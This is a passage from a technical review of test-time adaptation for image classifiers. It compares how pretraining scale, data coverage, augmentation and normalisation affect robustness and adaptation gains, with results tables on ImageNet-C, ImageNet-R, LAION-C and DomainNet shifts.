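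Entropy minimisation, pseudo-labels, caches and votes all amplify what the model already gets right. A better model supplies them with better pseudo-labels but leaves fewer errors to correct. These effects pull in opposite directions. As a rough illustration, let $e$ be the frozen model's error rate and suppose that adaptation corrects each error with probability $0.4(1-e)$, in proportion to the share of correct predictions, and does no harm elsewhere. The absolute gain is then $0.4\,e(1-e)$:

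| Frozen error | Absolute gain | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 points | 4% |
| 50% | 10.0 points | 20% |
| 20% | 6.4 points | 32% |
| 5% | 1.9 points | 38% |

As a model improves, the absolute gain from adaptation rises and then falls, while the share of errors removed keeps growing. A very weak model gains little because its pseudo-labels are poor. In practice, adaptation can even make it worse, as Wang and colleagues found with digits. A network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised the error to 79.8%. A network trained on the house numbers misclassified only 18.2% of handwritten digits, and one pass of Tent cut this to 10.0%.

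At the other end of the table, the illustration may overstate the benefit for large models because it treats all errors as equally correctable. A large model may already get right the low-confidence cases that an entropy step can flip. If its remaining errors are mostly confident, adaptation will reinforce them, and the relative reduction in error will shrink along with the absolute gain.

BN adaptation works differently because it doesn't use the model's predictions. Its benefit depends on how far the shift moves the features from their stored statistics, and broader pretraining data could reduce that movement by covering similar pictures in advance. This may be why Schneider and colleagues saw no benefit from BN adaptation in networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. For retrieved neighbours, model size is the more likely limit, because the labels are correct whatever the model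 predicts and, on Hübotter and colleagues' account, the gain should fade once the model is large enough to fit the whole distribution by itself.

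## How far scale alone improves robustness

Frozen models become more robust with scale, but how much depends on the kind of shift and on what the pretraining data contain.

### More pictures for the same model

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) made one of the cleaner comparisons of dataset sizes in *LAION-5B*. They collected billions of captioned pictures from web pages and trained CLIP models on two subsets, one with 400 million picture-caption pairs and one with 2.3 billion. The models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and process the patches together. ViT-B/32 uses patches 32 pixels wide, ViT-B/16 is the same network with 16-pixel patches, and ViT-L/14 is a larger network with 14-pixel patches. All of them classify zero-shot. The last row of the table covers ObjectNet, a set of photos that paid workers took of household objects in their own homes.

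| Accuracy (%) | B/32, 400M | B/32, 2.3B | B/16, 400M | L/14, 400M | L/14, 2.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.9 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 75.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 55.1 | 57.4 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 73.4 | 75.9 | 77.9 | 84.7 | 87.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49.4 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 59.6 | 63.3 |
| ObjectNet | 43.9 | 48.7 | 51.5 | 59.9 | 65.5 |

Training ViT-B/32 on nearly six times as much data cut its errors by 9% on ImageNet-R and 5% on ImageNet-V2. Errors on the ordinary ImageNet test also fell by 7.5%, so the model became better in general rather than specifically more robust. The gap between its accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 widened slightly, from 7.8 to 8.3 points.

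The same extra data removed 18% of ViT-L/14's errors on ImageNet-R, twice the share it removed for ViT-B/32. As a crude extrapolation, if each further sixfold increase in data removed the same share of each model's remaining errors, halving the errors on ImageNet-R would take over 200,000 times the data for ViT-B/32 and roughly 500 times for ViT-L/14. A small model can therefore use up the available useful data while still making many errors.

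The ViT-B/32 trained on more pairs also trained for longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size. Schuhmann and colleagues separated the two factors only on ordinary ImageNet images, where the larger dataset helped only in the longer training run. When ViT-B/32 saw 13 billion samples, counting repeats, it reached 62.9% with the smaller dataset and 62.6% with the larger one. At 34 billion samples, the scores were 64.1% and 65.5%.

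Model size mattered more than data size in these experiments. With the data fixed at 400 million pairs, moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 added 11.3 points on ImageNet-R and 10.3 on ImageNet-V2. Finer patches account for part of this gain. ViT-B/16 has almost exactly as many parameters as ViT-B/32, about 150 million including the text encoder, but its finer patches raised accuracy by 4.5 points on each set. The rest of the gain came with the step to ViT-L/14, which has 428 million parameters.

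The choice of training images can affect robustness more than their number. OpenAI also trained its original ViT-L/14 on 400 million pairs, from an unreleased dataset. That model scores 70.8% on ImageNet-A, while the LAION version scores 46.5%, and Schuhmann and colleagues have no explanation for the gap. On ImageNet-Sketch, the smaller LAION model scores 7.1 points higher than OpenAI's.

None of these results concerns corruptions. The closest comparable result is from Rusak and colleagues, whose ResNeXt101 had a 22% lower mean corruption error (mCE) when trained on Instagram pictures as well as ImageNet than when trained on ImageNet alone.

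### The strongest recent backbones

A backbone is the part of a network that turns an image into features. Researchers often test one with a linear probe, which keeps the backbone's weights fixed and trains only a linear classifier on top. *DINOv3* (2025) uses this test for a family of Meta backbones that learn from images without labels or captions. The family ranges from 22 million to 7 billion parameters, according to the list in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026). The classifier is trained on ordinary ImageNet images and is then tested unchanged on the shifted sets.

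DINOv3 scored 10 points higher than its predecessor, DINOv2, on ImageNet-R, 6 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 points higher on ObjectNet. It roughly matched Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2, two strong backbones trained on captioned images, on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-A it was just behind Perception Encoder and ahead of SigLIP 2. It was the most robust of all on ImageNet-C, so captions are evidently not necessary for robustness to corruption. But DINOv3 differs from DINOv2 in more than size, so its gains over DINOv2 can't be attributed to scale alone.

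The same family has been getting worse on another shift, in which objects appear in unusual surroundings. *Stranger Things* (2026) compares accuracy in such surroundings with accuracy in typical ones. With an ordinary linear probe, the gap was 19.3 points for the first DINO, 21.5 for DINOv2 and 23.9 for DINOv3, which was trained on about 1.7 billion pictures. Training the probe on pictures with objects pasted into them reduced DINOv3's gap to 6.0 points, but no such change to the probe eliminated it. *Stranger Things* attributes the remaining gap to the frozen features. Web pictures presumably show boats on water far more often than boats in kitchens, and more web pictures would only repeat the association.

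### Strong backbones and domain adaptation

Researchers encountered the question of scale and adaptation earlier in domain adaptation, which uses target data before deployment rather than during it. The plant's engineers would collect unlabelled pictures from the line, retrain the classifier on them together with their old labelled pictures, and then install it. These methods can train on the target pictures many times and still use the labelled ones, so their gains are only an indirect guide to what TTA can achieve.

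In *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested ConvNeXt-XL, a large convolutional network pretrained on 14 million images in 22,000 classes. They fine-tuned it on the ordinary photographs in Office-Home, and it averaged 83.5% accuracy on the other three domains without training on any images from them. The best adaptation method in their comparison, applied to a ResNet-50, reached 72.8%. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles, ConvNeXt-XL's lead was much smaller, at 45.3% against 44.8% for a method that also had several labelled source domains. A model pretrained on captioned images reached 50.3%.

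A strong backbone can beat an adapted weak one without adaptation, but adapting it can still help. Kim and colleagues applied CDAN, a 2018 method that trains the features until a second network can't tell source pictures from target pictures. It raised ConvNeXt-XL's accuracy from 83.5% to 89.5% on Office-Home and from 45.3% to 51.2% on DomainNet, removing 36% and 11% of the errors. Newer methods did worse on average, and some lowered accuracy. DANN, an older relative of CDAN, cut the same backbone's accuracy from 81.5% to 66.2% on pictures from wildlife cameras in new locations.

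Whether CDAN's gain shrank with the stronger backbone depends on how carefully the ResNet-50 baseline was trained. For ResNet-50 on Office-Home, earlier papers reported accuracies that average 51.7% without adaptation and 69.7% with CDAN over the same three domains, a gain of 18 points. But when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 themselves, it reached 64.1% without adaptation, which would reduce CDAN's gain to 5.6 points. With ConvNeXt-XL, CDAN gained 6.0 points, which is a third of the gain over the earlier baseline but slightly more than the gain over Kim and colleagues' baseline.

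Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024), in *UDA-Bench*, found this problem across the field. They took the published code of several methods, switched the adaptation off and got a different baseline from each. They then put the methods into one framework with common training settings and tried five backbones. On the shift from photographs to clip art in DomainNet, the best method improved ResNet-50's accuracy by 20% of its unadapted value, DeiT's by 10% and Swin's by 7%. (DeiT and Swin are small vision transformers.)

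This percentage is relative to accuracy, so it would shrink for a better model even if the gain in points stayed the same. ResNet-50 started from 44.9% accuracy and gained about 9 points, which removed about 16% of its errors. Swin started from 55.5% and gained about 4 points, which removed about 9% of its errors. The benefit was smaller for Swin on all of these measures. The unadapted Swin also slightly beat the best adapted ResNet-50, which reached 54.5%.

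This is good evidence that a better backbone can reduce the benefit of adaptation, but it isn't evidence about scale. All five backbones have between 22 and 30 million parameters and were trained on the same ImageNet images. They differ only in architecture and training recipe. More target data could not easily restore the gain from adaptation, since on this shift a quarter of the unlabelled images gave accuracy within a point of the full set.

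### What the pretraining data already cover

One explanation for why more pretraining data helps with shifted images is coverage: the model has already seen similar images. The web has many blurred snapshots, heavily compressed images and cartoon dogs, so a model trained on billions of web images has seen some of the kinds of images in ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. If this is right, scale reduces how many kinds of images are unfamiliar to the model without making it better at handling unfamiliar ones.

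If so, the content of the pretraining data should matter even when the amount stays the same. Kalluri and colleagues tested this by pretraining separate ResNet-50 models on one million images each from ImageNet, Places (a collection of scenes) and iNaturalist (used for its bird species). They then trained each model on a labelled source domain and tested it on another domain, with and without the adaptation method MemSAC. They excluded all iNaturalist classes that also occur in the bird test.

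| Pretraining pictures (1 million) | Bird drawings | Clip art | Places in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50.2 → 62.9 | 41.5 → 50.8 | 34.6 → 33.0 |
| Places | 40.8 → 54.2 | 35.1 → 41.9 | 42.0 → 40.2 |
| iNaturalist | 58.8 → 67.3 | 33.8 → 38.7 | 31.5 → 30.0 |

Each cell shows accuracy without adaptation, then with it. In every column, the model pretrained on the most relevant dataset has the highest accuracy without adaptation, 6 to 9 points above the runner-up. That lead is larger than the gain Schuhmann and colleagues' ViT-B/32 made on any of the five test sets from nearly six times as much data.

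Better pretraining coverage raises accuracy before adaptation on bird drawings, clip art and scenes in Asia, but the gain from adaptation shrinks only on bird drawings. There it falls from about 13 points with the other two pretraining datasets to under 9 with iNaturalist, as expected if coverage and adaptation make up for the same loss of accuracy. On clip art, the model with the best coverage gains the most, 9.3 points. For scenes in Asia, adaptation lowers accuracy whatever the pretraining.

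Developers can also create coverage by distorting their training pictures. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared versions of ViT-B/16 after fine-tuning them all on ImageNet. One version, pretrained on 14 million ImageNet pictures with strong augmentation (random alterations during training), got 66.5% on ImageNet-C, while another, pretrained on two billion LAION pairs, got 63.0%. Hwang and colleagues point out that the augmentation includes changes of brightness and contrast, which are also in the test. On ImageNet-R, where such alterations don't imitate the shift, the LAION model led by 68.8% to 56.8%.

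The ObjectNet results count against the most literal version of the explanation, that the model has seen the test pictures. ObjectNet's photographs never came from the web, so a web crawl is unlikely to contain them. Yet extra data helped Schuhmann and colleagues' models most on ObjectNet, by 4.8 points for ViT-B/32 and 5.6 for ViT-L/14. The models may still have benefited from seeing similar pictures, since the web contains plenty of other photographs of household objects from odd angles.

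### New distortions for web-trained models

A more direct test is to invent corruptions that the web doesn't contain. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. They argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer measures how models handle something new, and they built a replacement with six deliberately artificial distortions at five intensities. So that people could take the test too, they merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones such as dog, boat and chair, which means random guessing scores 6.25%. The scores below are averages over the intensities, and "best" means the best in each row.

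| Distortion | What it does | Best human | Best model | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 58.0 | 53.6 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short coloured strokes | 55.3 | 58.2 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the picture and its colour channels | 78.7 | 78.2 | 20.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 63.4 | 98.6 | 23.4 |
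| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping shapes | 40.4 | 81.0 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with patches of other pictures | 35.7 | 53.4 | 7.0 |

Li and colleagues support the claim that LAION-C's distortions are novel with FID, which measures the distance between two collections of pictures in a trained network's feature space. Using CLIP features, they found a distance of about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C. This agrees with the coverage explanation but doesn't isolate it, because a more destructive distortion would also move the features further and lower the accuracy, even if both kinds were equally absent from the training data. Li and colleagues set LAION-C's highest intensity so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than chance.

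Whatever makes a model good at ImageNet-C's familiar corruptions mostly helps with the new distortions too, which suggests that ImageNet-C scores reflect more than familiarity. Among 40 models with at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two tests (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means that the tests put $(1+0.66)/2$, or 83%, of the pairs of models in the same order.

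The size of the pretraining dataset is unlikely to be that common factor. An EVA model pretrained on about 30 million images had the best overall score, 67.5%, although EVA models learn to reproduce CLIP's features and so benefit indirectly from CLIP's much larger dataset. ViT-H, pretrained on two billion LAION pairs, scored 57.3%. OpenAI's ViT-L, a smaller model pretrained on 400 million pairs, scored 57.8%. ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, scored 19.9%, but it differs from the other models in almost every way.

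For the comparison with people, 19 students looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons, giving 11,400 answers in total. Their average accuracy was 47.0%, and the best student scored 55.2%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a subset of the pictures. A few years earlier, people easily beat models on similar tests.

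The models' biggest leads should be interpreted cautiously. Stickers hide about 66% of the object at the mildest intensity and 92% at the strongest, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then classify what remains of the background. A model that recognises a boat by the water around it would score well on the sticker images but badly on the unusual surroundings in *Stranger Things*. On mosaics and glitches, which degrade the whole picture, the best person and the best model scored within five points of each other.

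The human experiment also allowed for adaptation. Li and colleagues used different distortions in the practice rounds so that participants couldn't get used to the test distortions in advance. But each participant then saw 300 pictures with the same type of distortion, which gave them a fair opportunity to get used to it, while the models stayed frozen throughout.

### Pictures that CLIP already matches with their labels

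Pretraining coverage can also vary from image to image within a test set. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) used this variation to study methods that train on several labelled domains and are then tested on a new one, with no target data used in training. Most recent methods of this kind start from CLIP, so their gains might come from CLIP rather than from the methods themselves.

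Their first attempt followed the coverage explanation closely. For each test picture they found the most similar picture among LAION's 400 million and checked whether a close match predicted a correct answer. It did so only weakly. A much better predictor was the alignment between the picture and its correct label before any fine-tuning, measured as the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings:

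$$s(I,T)=\frac{\langle f_I(I),f_T(T)\rangle}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}$$

Here $f_I(I)$ is the embedding of the picture and $f_T(T)$ is that of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". Teterwak and colleagues discarded pictures that scored below 0.15, because too many had wrong labels, and those that scored above 0.4, because they often contained the class name as text. They split the rest at 0.21, where accuracy began to rise steeply. The table gives average accuracy on five collections of datasets for the same size of CLIP model.

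| | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on the target domain as well | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood, the best single method, keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP. It scores 6.3 points below a model trained on labelled examples from the target domain when images are well aligned, and 18.7 points below when they are poorly aligned. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit features learned in pretraining and add few new general ones.

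The problem is less general than the average suggests. About two thirds of the 18.7 points come from one dataset, the wildlife-camera pictures of TerraIncognita, where CLIPood gets 19.9% of the poorly aligned pictures right and the model with target labels gets 83.2%. On the poorly aligned part of Office-Home, CLIPood does better than that model, at 63.9% versus 61.9%.

The split is also partly circular. CLIP chooses the label with the highest cosine similarity, so pictures with low similarity to the correct label are almost by definition the ones it gets wrong. Some of these pictures are also hard in general, since even the model trained on target labels drops by 15 points. In most collections, the poorly aligned pictures tend to show smaller objects, sometimes within a wider scene. Having many similar pictures in the pretraining data is apparently not enough if the model never learned to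 connect them with the right word.

Entropy minimisation and pseudo-labels need the model's predictions to be mostly right, so they get the most reliable signal from images the pretrained model already classifies well. Zero-shot CLIP correctly classifies only 4.5% of the poorly aligned TerraIncognita images, so adaptation has plenty to gain there but almost no usable signal in the predictions.

### Robustness lost in fine-tuning

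The plant's engineers might download a large pretrained model, fine-tune it on a few thousand labelled parts and expect it to keep its robustness. Hwang and colleagues examined that expectation with eight shifted versions of ImageNet, including ImageNet-V2, -A, -R, -Sketch and -C. They fine-tuned a model on one of the sets and measured how its accuracy changed on the other seven:

$$RI_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\left(A_i^{(j)}-A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\right)$$

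$A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}$ is the accuracy on set $j$ before fine-tuning, $A_i^{(j)}$ is the accuracy on set $j$ after fine-tuning on set $i$, and $n$ is 8. The results are averaged over every choice of $i$.

Fine-tuning lowered the average accuracy of ViT-B/32 CLIP models on the shifted sets by 7.3 points after pretraining on 100 million LAION pairs, 23.8 points after 400 million and 33.0 points after two billion. Higher accuracy before fine-tuning does not fully explain the larger losses. The ViT-B/16 model pretrained on two billion pairs fell from 53.5% to 16.1%, ending below the model pretrained on 400 million pairs, which fell from 50.2% to 19.0%.

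Hwang and colleagues don't know the mechanism. They doubt that overfitting is the cause, because the models from the largest datasets learned the new data slowly and lost robustness early in the process. The amount of fine-tuning data clearly matters, since the damage was worse with fewer pictures per class. So does the number of weights that change. When they trained only the last layer of the ViT-B/16 from two billion pairs, the average loss was 2.0 points, compared with 38.1 when they trained everything. (These two figures are for a version that had already been through a round of ImageNet training.)

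These experiments used correct labels and ten passes over each dataset, so they don't measure what TTA does to a large model. But they give a reason to limit which parameters TTA can change. Tent adjusts under 1% of the parameters, and TPT leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged. Updating every weight on a short stream of unlabeled images would be riskier, and the risk seems to grow with the size of the pretraining dataset.

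### What a frozen score leaves open

Testing a frozen model measures $e_0$, the error before adaptation, but not $e_1$, the error after it. When more data lowers ViT-L/14's error on ImageNet-R from 15.3% to 12.6%, the largest possible gain from adaptation also falls by 2.7 points, but the actual gain could have risen or fallen.

LAION-C shows how much a large model can still improve. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their ViT-H on labelled pictures with the six distortions to check that the test was solvable. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. Most of these pictures still contained the information needed to classify them, but pretraining on two billion pairs had not taught the model to use it. The only way to find out how much of those 35 and 42 points a method could recover without labels is to adapt the model and measure its accuracy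 again.

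## Image classifiers before and after adaptation

Rusak and colleagues measured error before and after adaptation for networks ranging from a ResNet-50 to EfficientNet-L2, which had the best published score on ImageNet-C at the time. They adapted each network to corrupted images with entropy minimisation and with robust pseudo-labelling. In the convolutional networks, they changed only the scales and shifts after the batch-normalisation (BN) layers. They also applied BN adaptation to all of these convolutional networks except EfficientNet-L2.

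They chose the learning rate and the number of passes over the pictures using the four extra corruptions of ImageNet-C: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, saturation and spatter, so the 15 test corruptions had no influence on the settings. However, speckle noise and Gaussian blur closely resemble some of the test corruptions. Choosing settings this way also requires labels for the extra pictures, so the plant's engineers would need a labelled set of artificially degraded pictures of parts.

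### Seven networks on corrupted pictures

The table gives the mean corruption error (mCE) with robust pseudo-labelling, which usually did about a point better than entropy minimisation. "Distortions" means two aggressive augmentation recipes, DeepAugment and AugMix. The last column gives the share of the mCE that adaptation removed. This only approximates the relative error reduction, because the mCE weights each corruption by AlexNet's error.

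| Network | Parameters | Training beyond plain ImageNet | Frozen | Adapted | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | none | 76.7 | 50.5 | 34% |
| DenseNet161 | 28 million | none | 66.4 | 47.0 | 29% |
| ResNeXt101 | 88 million | none | 66.6 | 43.2 | 35% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | distortions | 53.6 | 41.7 | 22% |
| ResNeXt101 | 88 million | distortions | 44.5 | 34.8 | 22% |
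| ResNeXt101 | 88 million | 3.5 billion Instagram pictures | 51.7 | 40.9 | 21% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 480 million | 300 million JFT pictures, Noisy Student | 28.3 | 22.0 | 22% |

Adaptation lowers the error by 26.2 points for the plain ResNet-50 and by 6.3 points for EfficientNet-L2. The share of the error it removes falls much less, from 34% to 22%, and this fall doesn't follow model size. ResNeXt101 has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, yet adaptation removed almost the same share from both when they had the same training. After plain ImageNet training, it removed 34% for ResNet-50 and 35% for ResNeXt101. When training included distorted images, it removed 22% for both.

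The two groups differ in whether the network had any training that made it more robust. Adaptation reduced mCE by 21% or 22% in all four networks that had such training, although their frozen scores ranged from 53.6 down to 28.3. Within this group, the percentage reduction shows no sign of shrinking further as the frozen model improves. Four networks are too few to establish that the reduction is constant, but they don't support the claim that the gain approaches zero faster than the errors do.

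The frozen EfficientNet-L2 still beats every adapted smaller network in the table, the best of which scores 34.8. A large enough difference in data, size and training can therefore outweigh adaptation, even though adaptation would improve the large model too. EfficientNet-L2 also processes images at 475 pixels a side, compared with 224 for the others, which may contribute to its lead. Its gain from adaptation may be slightly understated. The table uses the published frozen score of 28.3, but Rusak and colleagues got 28.9 when they ran the network, which would make the gain 6.9 points, or 24% of the frozen score.

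### The same network with and without 3.5 billion more pictures

Two of the ResNeXt101 networks share an architecture and differ in whether their training included the Instagram pictures. Rusak and colleagues also tested both with BN adaptation alone:

| mCE | Frozen | BN adaptation | Robust pseudo-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet alone | 66.6 | 56.8 | 43.2 |
| With Instagram pictures | 51.7 | 51.8 | 40.9 |
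| Advantage of the extra pictures | 14.9 | 5.0\* | 2.3 |

\* Both networks with BN adaptation.

Extra pictures and adaptation are partial substitutes on this test. The extra pictures lowered the mCE by 14.9 points for a frozen network and 2.3 points for an adapted one. Adaptation lowered it by 23.4 points without the extra pictures and 10.8 points with them. If the two had corrected entirely different errors, using both would have lowered the mCE by 38.3 points, to 28.3. It fell by 25.7 points, so about a third of their combined benefit was duplicated.

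A better network has fewer errors for adaptation to remove, but this explains only part of the overlap. Adaptation removed 35% of the mCE of the network trained on ImageNet alone. If it had removed the same share from the network also trained on Instagram pictures, that network's mCE would have been 33.5 instead of 40.9.

For this pair, adaptation also helped more than extra training data. The adapted network, trained on 1.3 million pictures, scored 8.5 points better than the frozen network trained on 3.5 billion more. If the shift was like those in ImageNet-C, an engineer with the smaller-data network and enough unlabelled pictures from the line would have gained more by adapting it than by downloading the other network.

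The middle column explains much of the overlap. BN adaptation lowered the first network's mCE by 9.8 points but did not lower the second's. Pseudo-labelling, which starts from the new statistics, then removed another 13.6 points for the first and 10.9 for the second. The extra images therefore reduced the benefit of adaptation by 12.6 points, of which 9.9 came from the normalisation statistics and only 2.7 from the pseudo-labels. The pseudo-labels removed 24% of the remaining mCE for the first network and 21% for the second.

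The Instagram pictures may already have covered similar images, though Rusak and colleagues didn't measure the statistics directly. Researchers who tried only BN adaptation would have concluded that large-scale pretraining makes adaptation pointless, but adapting with pseudo-labels reduced the same network's error by a fifth.

The separate scores for each corruption show where the extra pictures still help after adaptation. Averaging the plain error rates within each group gives:

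| Error after pseudo-labelling (%) | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet alone | 39.4 | 37.1 | 31.3 | 29.5 |
| With Instagram pictures | 39.7 | 37.9 | 27.5 | 26.2 |

On noise and blur, pretraining on 3.5 billion images added no benefit beyond what adaptation already provided. Its remaining advantage is entirely in weather and digital corruptions. That advantage is 4.1 points on brightness, the mildest corruption, so part of it probably reflects better recognition of ordinary images.

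Distorting the training pictures kept a larger share of its benefit after adaptation than adding Instagram pictures did. Distortion improved the frozen ResNeXt101 by 22.1 points and the adapted one by 8.4, so 38% of the gain remained, compared with 15% for the Instagram pictures. The network may learn something from the distortions that recomputing statistics and sharpening predictions can't provide.

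The comparison between the two networks is imperfect because Instagram hashtags are looser labels than ImageNet's, and a network that learns from billions of pictures presumably takes many more training steps. Both networks also have the same number of parameters, so the comparison concerns only the amount of data and can't show whether a larger model would need adaptation less.

### Renditions, photographs and infographics

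Results are less uniform on natural shifts. For these tests, Rusak and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen on the four extra corruptions. They also built a test set, ImageNet-D, by matching 164 of DomainNet's classes to ImageNet labels, which let them test ImageNet classifiers on DomainNet's six styles without retraining. The table gives error rates before and after robust pseudo-labelling.

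| Error (%) | Plain ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-L2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 63.8 → 54.1 | 23.5 → 17.4 |
| Photographs | 40.1 → 37.3 | 29.2 → 27.9 |
| Paintings | 65.1 → 57.8 | 42.7 → 40.9 |
| Clip art | 76.0 → 63.6 | 45.0 → 37.9 |
| Sketches | 82.0 → 73.0 | 56.4 → 51.5 |
| Infographics | 89.6 → 85.1 | 77.9 → 94.3 |
| Quick drawings | 99.2 → 99.8 | 98.4 → 99.4 |

On ImageNet-R, adaptation reduced ResNet-50's error by 15% and EfficientNet-L2's by 26% in relative terms, so the larger model benefited more. On paintings, ResNet-50 benefited more, with a relative reduction of 11% compared with 4% for EfficientNet-L2. On clip art, both models' errors fell by about 16%. ImageNet-A doesn't allow a useful comparison with ResNet-50, but EfficientNet-L2's error there fell from 16.5% to 14.8%, a relative reduction of 10%.

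Adaptation raised EfficientNet-L2's error on ImageNet-D's infographics by 16.4 points, leaving it higher than the adapted ResNet-50's. This increase outweighed EfficientNet-L2's gains elsewhere in ImageNet-D. Averaged over the six styles, its error rose from 58.3% to 58.7%, while ResNet-50's fell from 75.3% to 69.4%.

Rusak and colleagues suspect poor pseudo-labels, since both models start with high error rates on infographics and quick drawings. That can't be the whole explanation, because the frozen EfficientNet-L2 classified 22% of the infographics correctly and ResNet-50 only 10%, yet EfficientNet-L2 got worse with adaptation and ResNet-50 improved. The cause may be the pattern of the mistakes rather than their number. ResNet-50 often classified infographics as "website", clip art as "comic book" and sketches as "envelope". If a model makes one such mistake consistently and confidently,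 pseudo-labels will reinforce it. There is no similar breakdown of EfficientNet-L2's mistakes. The two models also had different learning rates, and only ResNet-50 had BN adaptation.

### Tuning and repeated passes

The models in the main comparison adapted for different lengths of time. With robust pseudo-labelling, ResNet-50 made five passes over the test images, the plain ResNeXt101 four and the Instagram version two. EfficientNet-L2 made one, in batches of eight rather than 128, because of limited computing power. Rusak and colleagues also searched fewer settings for it and used only three of the extra corruptions.

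These differences probably favour the smaller models, but not by enough to explain the main result. On the extra corruptions, ResNet-50's mCE was 51.1 after one pass and 48.9 after five. For the matched ResNeXt101 pair, the Instagram pictures gave an advantage of 3.5 points after one pass and 2.7 points at each network's best setting. The benefits of extra data and adaptation therefore still overlap heavily with a single pass, but the extra pictures look slightly less valuable with repeated passes.

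The learning rate matters far more than the number of passes, and bad adaptation can hurt a strong model much more than good adaptation can help it. For EfficientNet-L2, a good learning rate lowered the mCE on the extra corruptions from 25.5 to 21.4, while a rate ten times higher raised it to 58.2.

Extra pretraining data made the networks more tolerant of high learning rates and repeated passes during adaptation. When entropy minimisation used ten times the best learning rate for the plain ResNeXt101, that network's mCE after one pass was 92.2, compared with 43.0 at the best rate. The version pretrained on Instagram pictures scored 40.4 at the higher rate and 40.9 at the lower one. Three further passes at the lower rate worsened the plain network's mCE from 43.0 to 46.7 but improved the Instagram version's from 40.9 to 39.1. At fifty times the lower rate, however, the Instagram version also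 deteriorated, to 58.6. If these results hold more widely, pretraining on more data reduces how much a network can gain from adaptation but makes adaptation safer to try.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, found similar sensitivity using TTAB, a common benchmark for test-time adaptation (TTA) methods. On small images with Gaussian noise, a bad combination of learning rate and number of steps cut Tent's accuracy by up to 59.2%. Taking more steps per batch first raised the accuracy of another method, SHOT, from 69.2% to 70.9%, then lowered it to 68.4%. Choosing these settings wasn't easy even with access to the test labels, because the model carries its changes forward, and the best setting for the current batch can leave it in a worse state for the next one.

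Zhao and colleagues also found that the benefit varies greatly with the starting model, depending on the properties of its features as well as its accuracy. They report that augmentation intended to improve robustness harms adaptation. Rusak and colleagues' results support part of this. Training with distortions cut ResNeXt101's gain from adaptation from 23.4 points to 9.7. However, the adapted network still scored better than the adapted plain version (34.8 against 43.2, where lower is better), so a smaller gain is a poor reason to prefer a less robust starting model.

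### Models that respond poorly to adaptation

Some well-trained networks gain almost nothing from adaptation methods that help others of the same size. Rusak and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 from BigTransfer, a family of pretrained networks that use group normalisation instead of BN. Before adaptation, its mCE was 55.0, far better than the plain ResNet-50's 76.7. Robust pseudo-labelling improved it by only 0.6 points, and entropy minimisation made it 1.4 points worse.

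A smaller experiment suggests that this difference comes from the normalisation layers rather than from better pretraining. Rusak and colleagues trained two versions of the same small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and tested them on corrupted copies. Entropy minimisation lowered the error from 18.6% to 18.0% with group normalisation and from 25.8% to 13.1% with BN layers, which reversed the ranking of the two networks. The same check at ImageNet scale would need a BigTransfer network with BN layers, and none has been released.

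How a model learned its features can matter just as much. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models*, Han, Park and colleagues (2025) compared four ViT-B/16 vision transformers. One learned from ImageNet labels, and the other three learned without labels, one each with DINO, iBOT and MoCo. Because these three had no classifier, Han and colleagues averaged each class's features over labelled ImageNet pictures and assigned every test picture to the class with the most similar average. The models then adapted continuously to a stream of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5.

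| ViT-B/16 pretrained with | Accuracy on ordinary pictures (%) | Frozen error under corruption (%) | After Tent (%) | After AWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 83.6 | 55.8 | 51.0 | 39.4 |
| iBOT | 65.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 48.1 |
| DINO | 63.1 | 69.2 | 67.3 | 53.0 |
| MoCo | 60.0 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 69.5 |

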